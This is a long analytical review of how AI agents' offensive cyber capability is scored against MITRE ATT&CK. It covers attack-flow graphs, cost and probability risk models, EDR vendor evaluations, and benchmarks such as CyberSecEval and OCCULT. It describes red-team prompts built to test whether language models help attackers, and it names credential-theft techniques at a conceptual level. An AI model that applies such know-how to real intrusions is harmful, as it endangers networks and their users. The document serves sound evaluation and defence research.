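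Weighting techniques by rarity would give an agent more credit for carrying out Pre-OS Boot than for checking an internet connection. A technique can be rare because it is difficult, but also because it is useless in most networks or because investigators seldom detect it. Weighting common techniques more heavily has the opposite bias, towards routine steps that many attackers take whether or not the attack needs them.

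No choice of weights solves the problem of the two agents. A has every tick that B has, so once both have earned their ticks, B cannot score higher than A under any positive weights. A weighted sum also lets a strong column make up for a missing one, but in an attack, skill at Discovery does not make up for being unable to reach the file server.

### Recording the order with Attack Flow

*Attack Flow v3* (2022), an early project page from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, notes that defenders usually track attacker behaviour one action at a time, although attackers usually combine actions in sequence. The project aimed to create a data format for these sequences, examples and a program for drawing them.

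Version 4 of *Attack Flow* appeared on 30 July 2026. Cunningham and Robbins (2026) introduce it with an intrusion in which investigators have found a foothold, signs of discovery, a move to another system and exfiltration. They note that a list of these techniques does not show what enabled each next step or where a defender could have interrupted the sequence. A flow shows these links as a graph of actions, conditions and operators. Conditions record what must be true before an action can follow, and operators join branches, for instance where an attacker needs either of two results or both.

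In the invented theft, the graph would have six stages, each with up to three actions joined by an "or". An evaluator could check whether an agent's techniques complete at least one route to the files. Both A's and B's do. If the move to the file server required a technique that B lacks, B would have no complete route, however many other techniques it had. A graph can therefore show a missing step that would not be visible in a weighted score.

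Slides from MITRE Engenuity's *Purple Teaming with Attack Flow* recommend that defenders work on the techniques at the start of a flow and on its chokepoints, the steps that the attacker's routes have in common, instead of trying to cover every technique. The same idea applies to the attacker. When A has only one technique for a step, which works 50% of the time, and three for each of the others, it completes 25.6% of its runs. Raising that one technique's success rate to 95% would raise this to 48.7%. Adding a fourth alternative at some other step would raise it only to 27.5%, although only this change increases the technique count.

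A flow of a real incident records the route that one attacker took and usually omits the others he could have taken, so an agent tested against it would appear to have failed if it reached the same goal by another route. The new version can fill gaps with a machine-learning model that suggests techniques likely to occur together with those already in the flow. Cunningham and Robbins tell analysts to validate the generated flows against the source material. This matters for scoring agents because two techniques can appear in the same reports without either depending on the other.

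A flow also doesn't include probabilities. It can show that both agents have a route, but the difference between their 1.6% and 73.5% chances of completing the attack comes from how reliably they perform the steps.

### Pricing the stages

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could make the slow, expensive or highly skilled stages of an attack quicker, cheaper or easier. The framework tracks the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

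Rodriguez and colleagues chose the attacks in the basket by analysing over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with incident records from Google's threat intelligence staff and Mandiant, its incident-response business. They settled on seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware, denial of service and attacks through previously unknown flaws. To find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or expertise, they used Mandiant's records and asked experts to estimate the relative resources each stage took in historical cases.

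In another invented case, the bottleneck is finding a usable flaw, which takes 40 of the attack's 50 days of work. Each of the five other steps takes two days. An agent that does those five steps with no human work saves ten days, or 20% of the total. An agent that only halves the time needed to find the flaw saves 20 days, or 40%. Yet the first agent covers five of the six steps and the second arguably covers none, since a human still has to finish finding the flaw.

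Their benchmark has 50 hacking challenges that Pattern Labs had kept private, so that models could not have seen them in training. In each challenge, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", using at most 30 commands. The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on it.

| Difficulty | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Strawman (basic check) | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
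| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |
| Total | 11 of 50 |

The failures are consistent with the chance of success falling as an attack requires more steps. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the model often made simple syntax errors, which hurt it most in tasks with many steps, and that it fell back on generic strategies or got stuck repeating small variations of the same attempt. Its success rate was 40% in operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and about 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. They suggest that the operational security tasks may have depended less on long sequences of perfect syntax.

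The score of 11 comes from one model in an early round of tests and is no guide to the agents of late 2026. Scores on such challenges rose quickly even within 2025. On Cybench, a different set of 40 hacking challenges, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 60%, according to a SaferAI report published that December.

The framework itself has held up better, although its use of real misuse data needs care. The benchmark includes weights for techniques based on how common they are in the wild, which ties the test to what attackers do. But the 12,000 instances are attempts to use AI, and a request for help with a step doesn't show that the help worked. The data may also miss attackers who use other companies' models or run their own. And a common technique isn't necessarily essential to an attack.

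Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to turn the test results into a "cost differential score" for how much a model lowers the cost of the attacks in the basket. This score reflects an attacker's interests better than a technique count does. But an agent that lowers the cost of one stage may still be unable to complete the others, so the score is a better measure of how much a model helps a human attacker than of what an agent can do alone.

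### Multiplying the stages

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a SaferAI report by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), presents nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It uses ATT&CK's tactics as the steps of an attack, estimates how much AI would help at each, and gives a probability that the whole attack succeeds. Each model calculates expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

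The success probability is a product of conditional probabilities. With *sᵢ* for success at tactic *i* and *B* for the AI system's score on a hacking benchmark, the formula is

$$P(\text{attack}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

Each factor is the chance of succeeding at a tactic given that the previous one succeeded, so this method, unlike the simple calculation, doesn't assume that tactics are independent. Experts can rate Lateral Movement as more likely to succeed for an attacker who already has administrator rights than for one who starts from nothing. The shared benchmark score also partly accounts for steps tending to succeed or fail together.

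Murray and colleagues include a tactic only if a failure there could defeat the whole attack. Their ransomware model, in which a criminal group of about ten people attacks a small company, includes 11 of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. It omits Persistence, the ability to stay in a network after a restart or a password change, because a fast attacker can manage without it. But they also cite Coveware, a ransomware response company, which found Persistence in 82% of the ransomware attacks it observed in 2022. A score weighted by frequency would therefore give Persistence a high weight, even though it is not a necessary step in the model.

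The report treats alternative techniques in three ways. Under AND, the attacker needs all of them. Under OR, any one is enough and the attacker may try them all. Under CHOICE, any one is enough but the attacker can try only one per attack. The value of agent A's breadth depends on which rule applies. With three alternatives at 50% each, a step succeeds with a probability of 87.5% under OR and 50% under CHOICE, so with the same techniques A completes 44.9% of its attacks under OR and 1.6% under CHOICE. The report's OR formula assumes that techniques are independent, so it doesn't hold for alternatives that rely on the same weakness.

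Without AI, the ransomware group succeeds in about 10% of its attempts. Two of the 11 tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, have probabilities close to 100% in the model because an attack can't begin without them. The other nine must then average about 77%. Small improvements at many steps can add up. Raising all nine from 77% to 85% would more than double the group's success rate.

The model simplifies the links between steps by treating each tactic as either a success or a failure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that good reconnaissance can lead to a better choice of victim and a more convincing phishing email, which raises the odds of success later on. They account for this in the probabilities of the later tactics. When an attack uses a tactic several times, as with moves between machines, they ask experts for one joint probability, because an attacker who has found a method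 that works will often reuse it, which probably makes the second move easier than the first.

They considered a full attack tree for a typical network, with every route and branch, but rejected it because no single network is representative, data on specific networks is sparse, and a tree might need more estimates than experts could supply. As a result, the model does not include alternative routes through the network.

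Even the simpler model needed many estimates. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached gave two rounds of estimates for the ransomware model, with a discussion in between. Each round required 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large.

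The results are therefore uncertain, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the espionage scenario the estimate fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, so the drop looks more like an artefact than a real effect. The report's summary lists Execution, Impact and Initial Access as the tactics where AI helps most, while its results section adds Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation.

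They still make good use of ATT&CK. They name the steps of an attack after its tactics, leave out those an attack can do without, and estimate how likely the attacker is to get through the rest. Technique counts are not part of the calculation. The weakness is that the probabilities rest on expert judgement about what a benchmark score implies, whereas a coverage score rests on observed successes, though these may imply little about a complete attack.

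### From completing an attack to doing damage

Even a perfect estimate of an agent's chance of completing an attack would not measure the risk it poses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that risk depends on a harmful use, how often attackers will adopt it and how much damage it does. A capability test identifies a harmful use and gives some evidence of how reliably a model performs it. Adoption also depends on whether the model saves attackers money, lets them attack more targets at once, needs little expertise and gets past existing defences.

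Phishing is their main example. Language models could write fluent phishing emails by 2023, yet phishing reports to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center did not rise notably that year. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, saw a sudden drop in phishing after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. If losing free addresses hurts phishers more than fluent text helps them, writing emails was probably not their bottleneck.

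Lukošiūtė and Swanda also mention Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails obviously suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. In that case, a test of convincing writing measures the wrong skill. However, the statistics are from the first years after ChatGPT's release, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that adoption may simply have been slow. The statistics also provide little evidence about agents that can carry out several stages of an attack without help.

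The ransomware model shows how much the other factors matter. Murray and colleagues estimate that there are most likely ten such groups, each making 200 attempts per year. At a 10% success rate, this gives about 200 successful attacks a year. An AI tool would add another 200 by doubling either the success rate or the number of attempts each group makes. The estimate of attempts ranges from 75 to 500 and is partly derived from the assumed success rate, because attackers publish almost nothing about their failures.

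Other researchers use similar networks of dependent factors to decide when a risk has become too large. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) models AI-enabled phishing with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each one changes the odds of others. A model's ability to write convincing messages and use outside tools affects the probability that attacks succeed, and the network estimates the probability of crossing a defined threshold.

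Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They say ATT&CK gives insight into real attacks, but find that such frameworks lack the causal structure to trace how a particular AI capability makes an attack possible. They think Bayesian networks can express that structure, though large ones are hard to compute and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers. Murray is an author of both this paper and the SaferAI report, so the two are not independent support for the method.

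The question has some bearing on regulation. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act tells developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods for risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are.

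## What security product tests have shown about technique coverage

Security companies have advertised their products' ATT&CK coverage for years, and MITRE has tested those products since 2018. The results are the longest record of what happens to a technique count once sales depend on it. Most of the products are endpoint detection and response (EDR) systems, which run on individual computers, record what programs do, and raise an alarm or step in when the activity looks like an attack. Vendors advertise coverage of either techniques or the steps in a test attack.

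### How MITRE runs an evaluation

Vendors volunteer for ATT&CK Evaluations. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE prepares a round. Intelligence staff choose an attacker and reconstruct its behaviour from reports, malware samples and alerts. Developers turn this into a complete break-in on a specially built victim network, writing their own tools where necessary. Detection engineers then examine the traces of the attack and decide what a product should detect, and on what evidence.

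The evaluators run two kinds of test. In a detection test, they let the attack finish and record what the product reported at each step. In a protection test, they let the product intervene and record where it stopped the attack. The 2024 round added short sequences of techniques that attackers often use together, which MITRE called micro emulations in its Business Wire release.

In *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) count 174 substeps but only 46 techniques in the round that imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, so each technique came up nearly four times on average. This repetition is useful because it can reveal differences that a single tick per technique would hide. In that round, the vendor AhnLab's product raised alarms for some file downloads but missed others that used the same Windows tool and came from the same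 address.

MITRE grades each substep "None" if the product recorded nothing and "Telemetry" if it recorded the event without judging it malicious. The three higher grades are for alarms that only call the event malicious, alarms that also give the attacker's tactic, and alarms that name the technique as well. MITRE also marks detections that arrived late or appeared only after the vendor changed the product's settings during the test.

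MITRE publishes these grades for every vendor but leaves others to calculate any overall scores. Readers "will not find scores, rankings, or ratings", according to MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*. Trifiletti explains that the aim is to help organisations find the tools that suit their own networks. She also quotes a MITRE vice president who compares the evaluations to the certificates that builders earn for meeting safety standards, although a certificate implies a pass mark and MITRE doesn't set one.

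### Three percentages from one test

Shen and colleagues analysed the four rounds from 2018 to 2022, which included 37 vendors and about 16,400 recorded detections. CrowdStrike had claimed 100% detection coverage across all 20 steps of the Carbanak and FIN7 round, but two other figures can be calculated from the published data for its product in that round.

| What counts as one unit | Result | Share |
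|---|---|---|
| Step, as CrowdStrike advertised it | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Substep that the product recorded | 152 of 174 | 87% |
| Substep that raised an alarm | 64 of 174 | 37% |

CrowdStrike presumably counted a step as detected if its product detected any part of it. Each figure is useful, since an investigator reconstructing a break-in can work with recorded events, while an analyst on the night shift needs an alarm.

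The numerator was also a problem, because a single substep could produce several detections in that round. *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade publication IT-Administrator, notes that a rate computed from them could exceed 100%. Shen and colleagues list 7,350 detections by 29 vendors on 174 substeps, an average of almost 1.5 per product per substep. In the 2022 round, MITRE counted only the most informative detection per substep.

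Shen and colleagues tried to improve on the raw counts with a weighted score that they call confidence:

$$C = \frac{4D_{\text{technique}} + 3D_{\text{tactic}} + 2D_{\text{general}} + D_{\text{telemetry}}}{4D_{\text{visible}}}$$

Each *D* is a number of substeps, and *D*visible is the number that the product recorded. A product that only records events scores 25%, and one that names the technique every time scores 100%. The score reflects the quality of the reports, but a product that recorded only ten of 174 substeps and named the technique for all ten would also score 100%, so readers need to see the visibility figure alongside it.

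### The round of December 2025

On 10 December 2025 MITRE published its first round of product tests to include an attack in the cloud. According to MITRE (2025), one scenario imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks staff into giving up access and then exploits cloud services. The other imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. The round also covered the Reconnaissance tactic for the first time, and MITRE gave more weight to blocking attacks and to alarms that analysts can act on.

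IT-Administrator made its own count of the results, accepting only alarms that named the tactic or the technique and needed no change of settings during the test. Three of the eleven products detected 89 or 90 of the 90 steps, with no false alarms. The median was 33 and the lowest result was 10.

SecurityWeek (2025) reports that several of the eleven vendors boasted of 100% rates. Sophos claimed to have detected every substep and earned the highest grade for 86 of the 90 (*Sophos XDR Delivers 100% Detection Coverage in the Latest MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation*, KBI.Media). CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection and 100% protection without false positives, according to *CrowdStrike hits 100% in latest MITRE ATT&CK tests* (Mitchell, 2025). The strict count suggests that some near-perfect claims were fair accounts of the test, but it doesn't show whether a product would do as well against a different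 attacker.

The total also doesn't show where a product fails. One vendor's product detected 23 of 28 steps in the Mustang Panda espionage scenario and none of the 62 in the Scattered Spider cloud scenario. Its overall score of 26% could be mistaken for mediocre detection in both. The median product detected 19 of the 28 Mustang Panda steps and 21 of the 62 Scattered Spider steps.

A product can reach full coverage by raising an alarm at everything, and MITRE began to measure false alarms only in 2024. After that year's round, William Booth, who managed the evaluations, said in an interview that MITRE reproduced that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that three products blocked something in a 2025 test made up entirely of harmless activity. MITRE dropped another protection test, about an attacker who tampers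 with a company's login service, because the malicious actions were too hard to tell from an administrator's ordinary work. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful of alerts per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds.

### Tuning, and the vendors who left

IT-Administrator calls the evaluation an open-book test. MITRE names the attacker months in advance, the techniques are in the public catalogue, and vendors configure their products for the scenario. The strict count excludes detections that needed changes during the run, but it can't correct for this earlier preparation. The article quotes Brook Chelmo, who works in marketing at the security company Exabeam, on a "MITRE Mode", a version of a product with settings that nobody would use in normal operation. A marketer's criticism of other vendors is weak evidence, but the complaint is common. When Field Effect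 (2026), a Canadian security company, announced that it would join the 2026 evaluations, it promised to do so without "scenario-specific adjustments", which suggests that some vendors make them.

SecurityWeek quotes a warning that vendors who claim 100% are probably showing only the flattering parts of the results, using unrealistic settings, or treating the evaluation as a competition.

The number of vendors taking part in MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations fell from about 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft withdrew from the 2025 round in June. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, said the company wanted to put its resources into its internal security programme and new products. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew in September for similar reasons. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations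 Test* (2025), Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, accepted that the evaluation demands a lot of work. He said MITRE makes each round harder than the last and may have gone too far, and that a yearly forum where vendors helped to set the objectives had lapsed. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which stayed in, complained of "vendor theater" and said vendors were spending heavily on publicity rather than security.

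The official reasons can't fully explain Palo Alto Networks' withdrawal. Its statement on leaving cites perfect technique-level results in the two previous rounds, and a vendor with a perfect score has little to gain from a harder test. The company has also kept entering tests run by others. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) lists it among the participants in PIVOT, which the British company SE Labs presented on 15 September 2026. PIVOT's testers follow complete attack chains and record whether a product detected the attack, stopped it in time, or detected it but let the attacker get further. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027.

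The Austrian test laboratory AV-Comparatives also runs whole attacks. Its *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products, including Palo Alto's, passed a combined threshold of 92% over 50 attack scenarios modelled on ATT&CK. This is a clearer verdict than MITRE gives, but the laboratory doesn't name the three products that fell short, so buyers can't see the failures as they can in MITRE's data.

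MITRE created an advisory council for ATT&CK in February 2026 and promised to revive the vendor forum for that year's round of tests. The results had apparently not been published by mid-September, when Poireault's count of participants ended with 2025.

### One rule for a whole technique

Vendors also claim coverage without any test, by labelling their detection rules with the ATT&CK techniques the rules are meant to catch. A rule is a search pattern, for example for a certain program starting with certain options. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) examined the labelled rules of three commercial products as they stood in October 2022, when ATT&CK had 191 Enterprise techniques.

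| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques with at least one rule | Coverage | Coverage by high-risk rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | no risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |

The last column leaves out rules that the vendor rates as low or medium risk. Analysts are less likely to follow up alarms from these rules, so about half of Splunk's and Elastic's coverage depends on rules with little operational value. Sigma, a free collection of rules from many contributors, reached 79% coverage, which also fell when Virkud and colleagues removed the less critical rules.

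A technique counts as covered if a product has at least one rule for it. Between 10% and 13% of the techniques these products covered had only one rule. Carbon Black had 142 rules for System Binary Proxy Execution, in which an attacker runs malicious code through a trusted system program, and the technique still counted only once.

Figures from Picus, a company that sells attack simulations, show how much a single rule can miss. According to Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026), Picus customers' defences blocked one well-known password-stealing tool 94% of the time when it took logins from the usual place in memory, 17% when it used other places in memory, and 3% when it read them from the Windows registry. All three methods fall under OS Credential Dumping, so a vendor that blocked only the first could claim to cover the technique.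 Picus profits from bad news about defences, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

None of the three commercial products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques, and Virkud and colleagues used the ATT&CK descriptions to find out why. For 21 of the 53, the known detection methods would not work well, often because they would set off too many false alarms. Another 13 target systems other than the computers the products monitor, and eight take place on other people's websites. A rule to detect an attacker reading the company's own website would also flag ordinary visitors, so full coverage would be a reason to doubt a product's rules.

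### The same behaviour under different labels

Virkud and colleagues also checked whether vendors use technique labels consistently. They found 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware or a known software flaw, for which at least two of the commercial products had dedicated rules. The products had no technique label in common for 19 of these threats and agreed completely on the labels for only one. The products shared 37 of the 296 labels in total.

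Some of this disagreement is harmless. A criminal group does many things, and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. The three products used 14 technique labels for FIN7 with no overlap, possibly because they detect different parts of its attacks.

In a case study by Virkud and colleagues, Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of a network lookup program but labelled them differently. Elastic chose Application Layer Protocol, under Command and Control, and Splunk chose Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, under Exfiltration. The same activity would therefore look to an Elastic analyst like an intruder controlling a compromised machine, and to a Splunk analyst like data theft. Virkud and colleagues consider both labels reasonable because the descriptions in ATT&CK are too general to show which is right. They also found similar rules with different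 labels within one product.

A MITRE staff member said this variety in labels might even be a good thing. That is plausible when an experienced analyst reads the label as an explanation, but it is a problem when a manager adds the labels up, because the same rule fills different cells depending on who wrote it.

### MITRE's guidance

MITRE has long advised against how vendors use its ATT&CK catalogue. Virkud and colleagues report that MITRE advises users not to treat the techniques as a bingo card or assume that detecting one way of performing a technique is sufficient. MITRE describes its evaluations as a starting point without winners and says that techniques are not all equal. Its staff said the most common misconception was that ATT&CK lists everything attackers do. Clancy warns against comparing results across evaluation rounds, because each round imitates a different attacker.

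The guidance doesn't seem to have much effect on buyers. Staff at a cyber risk assessment company told Virkud and colleagues that the company's customers often chose products by advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean 90% secure. Virkud and colleagues blame the market more than MITRE, because vendors need sales pitches and consultants need something to recommend. But they want MITRE to do more to explain how not to use the catalogue.

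### When the attacker gets the score

Labelling disagreement affects a score for AI agents more than MITRE's evaluations. MITRE writes the attack first and labels its substeps, so all products in a round are tested against the same list. An agent given only an objective chooses its own actions, and somebody has to label them afterwards from the logs. If graders disagree as much as the vendors did, they could report different technique counts for the same run. A generous grader could also give several labels to one action, as vendors did with 15.5% of their rules.

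Developers can also tune a scaffold to a known exercise, just as vendors tune their settings. MITRE's emulation plans are public, so they may be in a model's training data. A private or newly written scenario would help with both problems.

An attacker needs only one way of performing a technique, but the Picus figures show that the choice of method matters a great deal on a defended network. An agent that used the first method for OS Credential Dumping would usually have failed there, while one that used the registry would usually have succeeded. An evaluator testing on a network without defences would credit both agents equally.

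The gaps in the products' coverage are weak evidence about what agents can do. An agent can collect information about a company's staff from social media, even though no EDR product could notice it. On an isolated test network, however, the agent would have no opportunity to do this, so the technique would also be missing from its coverage score, but for a different reason.

The biggest difference is that a defender can defeat an attack by catching it once in time, while the attacker has to get through every step. If a product raises an alarm at 37% of steps, the share in the CrowdStrike example, and the alarms are independent, it raises at least one alarm in 94% of six-step attacks. An agent that succeeds at 37% of steps, with one try at each, completes 0.3% of such attacks. The 94% is too optimistic, because alarms cluster on the noisy steps and an analyst may overlook one among hundreds.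 Still, low step coverage is much less damaging to a detector than to an attacker.

Splitting an attack into pieces also appears to make it harder for security products to block and easier for AI agents to carry out. In the 2022 round, the evaluators ran four parts of one connected attack as separate protection tests. The participating products' block rates for the four parts were 73%, 55%, 68% and 91%, against 95% for each of the first two tests in the round. Shen and colleagues think products had too little context to recognise an isolated piece as an attack, although some of the pieces were also stealthier than the other tests. Isolated pieces are easier for an agent because it starts each one with everything it needs.

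## Question tests mapped to attack techniques

The cheapest way to test an AI model on ATT&CK techniques is to ask it about them. The evaluator needs no victim network, and software can grade thousands of answers, each filed under a technique or tactic. Meta published such a test in 2023, mainly to learn whether models would agree to help an attacker. In 2024, MITRE researchers published tests of how good that help would be.

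### Willingness to help

For Meta's test, described in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), security engineers wrote three types of sentence fragment: openings such as "As a researcher", contexts such as a request for a harmless example, and descriptions of attacker behaviour. They joined every opening to every context and every behaviour, and a language model rewrote the results to make them more varied. This gave 100 prompts in each of ten ATT&CK categories.

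Each tested model answered every prompt three times, giving 3,000 answers. Software first searched each answer for refusal phrases. If it found none, one language model described what the answer would mean for an attack, and a second judged whether it would help an attacker. The score is the share of answers judged helpful to an attacker.

Seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families helped with 52% of the requests on average (the paper also gives 53%). The researchers checked 465 answers by hand. The automatic method was right about 94% of the answers it marked as helpful, but it found only 84% of the helpful ones. These rates suggest the true share of requests the models helped with is nearer 58%. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious prompts, the 2023 release has no statistic on agreement between human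 raters.

The models were most willing to help with reconnaissance and discovery, and least willing to help attackers run malicious code or hide. Bhatt and colleagues explain that the first two kinds of request are more ambiguous, since administrators also scan networks. One of their numbered findings is worded to mean the opposite, apparently by mistake. The differences between categories therefore depend partly on how suspicious a request sounds, which has little to do with how hard the technique is.

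The score also mixes willingness with skill, because an answer has to be useful to count. A model that never refuses but gives useful help half the time would score 50%, and so would one that refuses half the requests and gives useful help with the rest. The Code Llama models, which specialise in programming, helped more often than the Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that these models were better at coding and may also have had less safety training.

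The ten categories left out four of the 14 tactics that ATT&CK then had: Resource Development, Initial Access, Credential Access and Impact. A model could have readily helped steal passwords without any effect on its score. One printed example also puts crawling websites for information about an organisation under Execution, although it belongs under Reconnaissance. Meta's later *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) came closer to the actual risk by studying whether the model Llama 3 405B made novice and experienced attackers faster or more skilled.

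### OCCULT and its three dimensions

In spring 2024, MITRE researchers began work on OCCULT (Offensive Cyber Capability Unified LLM Testing), a framework for designing tests, with three example benchmarks. That August, Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024) wrote in their slides for a talk, *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, that defenders could barely make sense of existing test results and that evaluators should tie tests to real attack scenarios.

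The framework classifies a test along three dimensions. The first is the part of an attack that the test covers, which the researchers describe with ATT&CK's tactics. The second is the model's role, which can be to answer a human attacker's questions, work alongside attack software such as Caldera, or run an operation alone. The third is reasoning power, meaning how much planning, perception of the surroundings and adaptation the test requires. ATT&CK helps only with the first dimension, so a test could cover every tactic while requiring only recall.

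| Benchmark | What the model does | How evaluators score it | Role and reasoning power in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACTL | Answers multiple-choice questions about an attack scenario | Share of correct answers | Assistant, low |
| BloodHound Equivalency | Finds the accounts or machines that match a description | Overlap with the answer of an existing tool | Assistant, low |
| CyberLayer | Chooses an attacker's actions in a simulated network | Number of actions needed to reach the goal | Works with attack software, medium |

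Under the 2024 scheme, none of the three benchmarks had the model run an operation alone, and none demanded a high level of reasoning. The best-known OCCULT result comes from TACTL, which is at the low end of the scales for both autonomy and reasoning.

### TACTL, the multiple-choice test

The Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL) consists of questions that a red-teaming specialist wrote around attack scenarios. In the first scenario, an attacker tries to take control of a company's Windows domain, the central system that manages its accounts and computers. Software changes details in the questions each time, such as addresses and user names, so a model can't rely on memorised answers, though it may still recognise the type of question.

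In the 2024 version, models averaged 70% correct. They did well on Gather Victim Network Information and badly on Permission Groups Discovery and Brute Force. In February 2025, *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, was the first model to answer over 90% of the TACTL questions correctly.

According to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, the short form has 30 questions covering 44 techniques. DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly, while Mixtral 8x22B scored 60%. On a longer form with 183 questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.8% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 85.2%, or 168 and 156 correct answers. The models averaged under 50% on Password Spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts, and on Kerberoasting, in which the attacker obtains encrypted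 login tickets and works out the passwords behind them. Password Spraying is a kind of Brute Force, so part of the weakness from 2024 remained. Both techniques belong to Credential Access, and a total score of 85% or 90% would not reveal a weakness in that tactic.

With 30 questions for 44 techniques, many questions must have several labels. A correct answer to one of these counts toward several techniques, and a wrong answer doesn't show which technique the model misunderstood. The perfect score on the short form is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that answers 91.8% of such questions correctly would get all 30 right about 8% of the time.

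Scores also depend on the format of the questions. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), by Meta and CrowdStrike, tests skills that defenders need, and its questions can have several correct answers. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* reports that random guessing would get 0.63% of the CyberSOCEval malware questions exactly right, while models scored between the teens and the high twenties in percentage terms. Models scored 43% to 53% on the threat intelligence questions. Much of the gap between these scores and DeepSeek-R1's 91.8% could come from the format and the material, so the gap doesn't show that models know attack far better than defence.

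### BloodHound Equivalency

Most large companies manage their accounts, computers and permissions with Microsoft's Active Directory. Permissions can pass through several layers of groups, so an ordinary employee may have more access than anyone intended. The program BloodHound, used by both attackers and defenders, maps these relationships as a graph and finds routes to powerful accounts.

In this benchmark, the evaluators generate a random Active Directory and run BloodHound's standard queries on it. They give the model the same data and a plain-English description of each query, and the model has to find the answer itself. They treat BloodHound's answer as correct and count how many objects the model's answer shares with it. In 2024, they ran each model on 12 queries three times. Cyber Security News reports that Llama 3.1 405B found 52.5% of the high-value targets but reached only 35% when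 it had to find the most privileged users open to Kerberoasting.

Nguyen and Vu, in *Toward Human-Aware Active Directory Defense with Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), reused ten of OCCULT's queries on five small artificial networks. The model wrote database queries, which they then ran. A version of Mixtral wrote queries that the database could read 80% of the time, but only 34% gave a correct answer. Extra training on similar queries raised these rates to 94% and 42%. When asked for the domain's administrators, the model sometimes searched for names containing "Domain Admin" instead of following group membership. This returned a plausible list but could leave out powerful accounts.

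Nguyen and Vu adopted OCCULT's pass rule, which counts an answer as correct if it contains at least half of the true objects. They warn that this may overstate the answers' usefulness, since the missing objects can include the accounts that matter most. If a network has ten administrators, a list of five passes, but a defender who relied on it would leave the other five unprotected, and an attacker may need only one account. The rule as they describe it also has no penalty for wrong entries, so a model that listed every account in the network would pass.

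### CyberLayer, the simulated attack

CyberLayer, the least exam-like of these tests, generates artificial networks with their own users, files and firewalls, and lets the model choose among more than 60 actions based on real tools. Marissa Dotter of MITRE, interviewed in Infosecurity's *MITRE: Russian APT28's LameHug, a Pilot for Future AI Cyber-Attacks*, says the simulation should be indistinguishable from a real terminal. The researchers record every event, so they can see the traces an attack leaves as well as its outcome.

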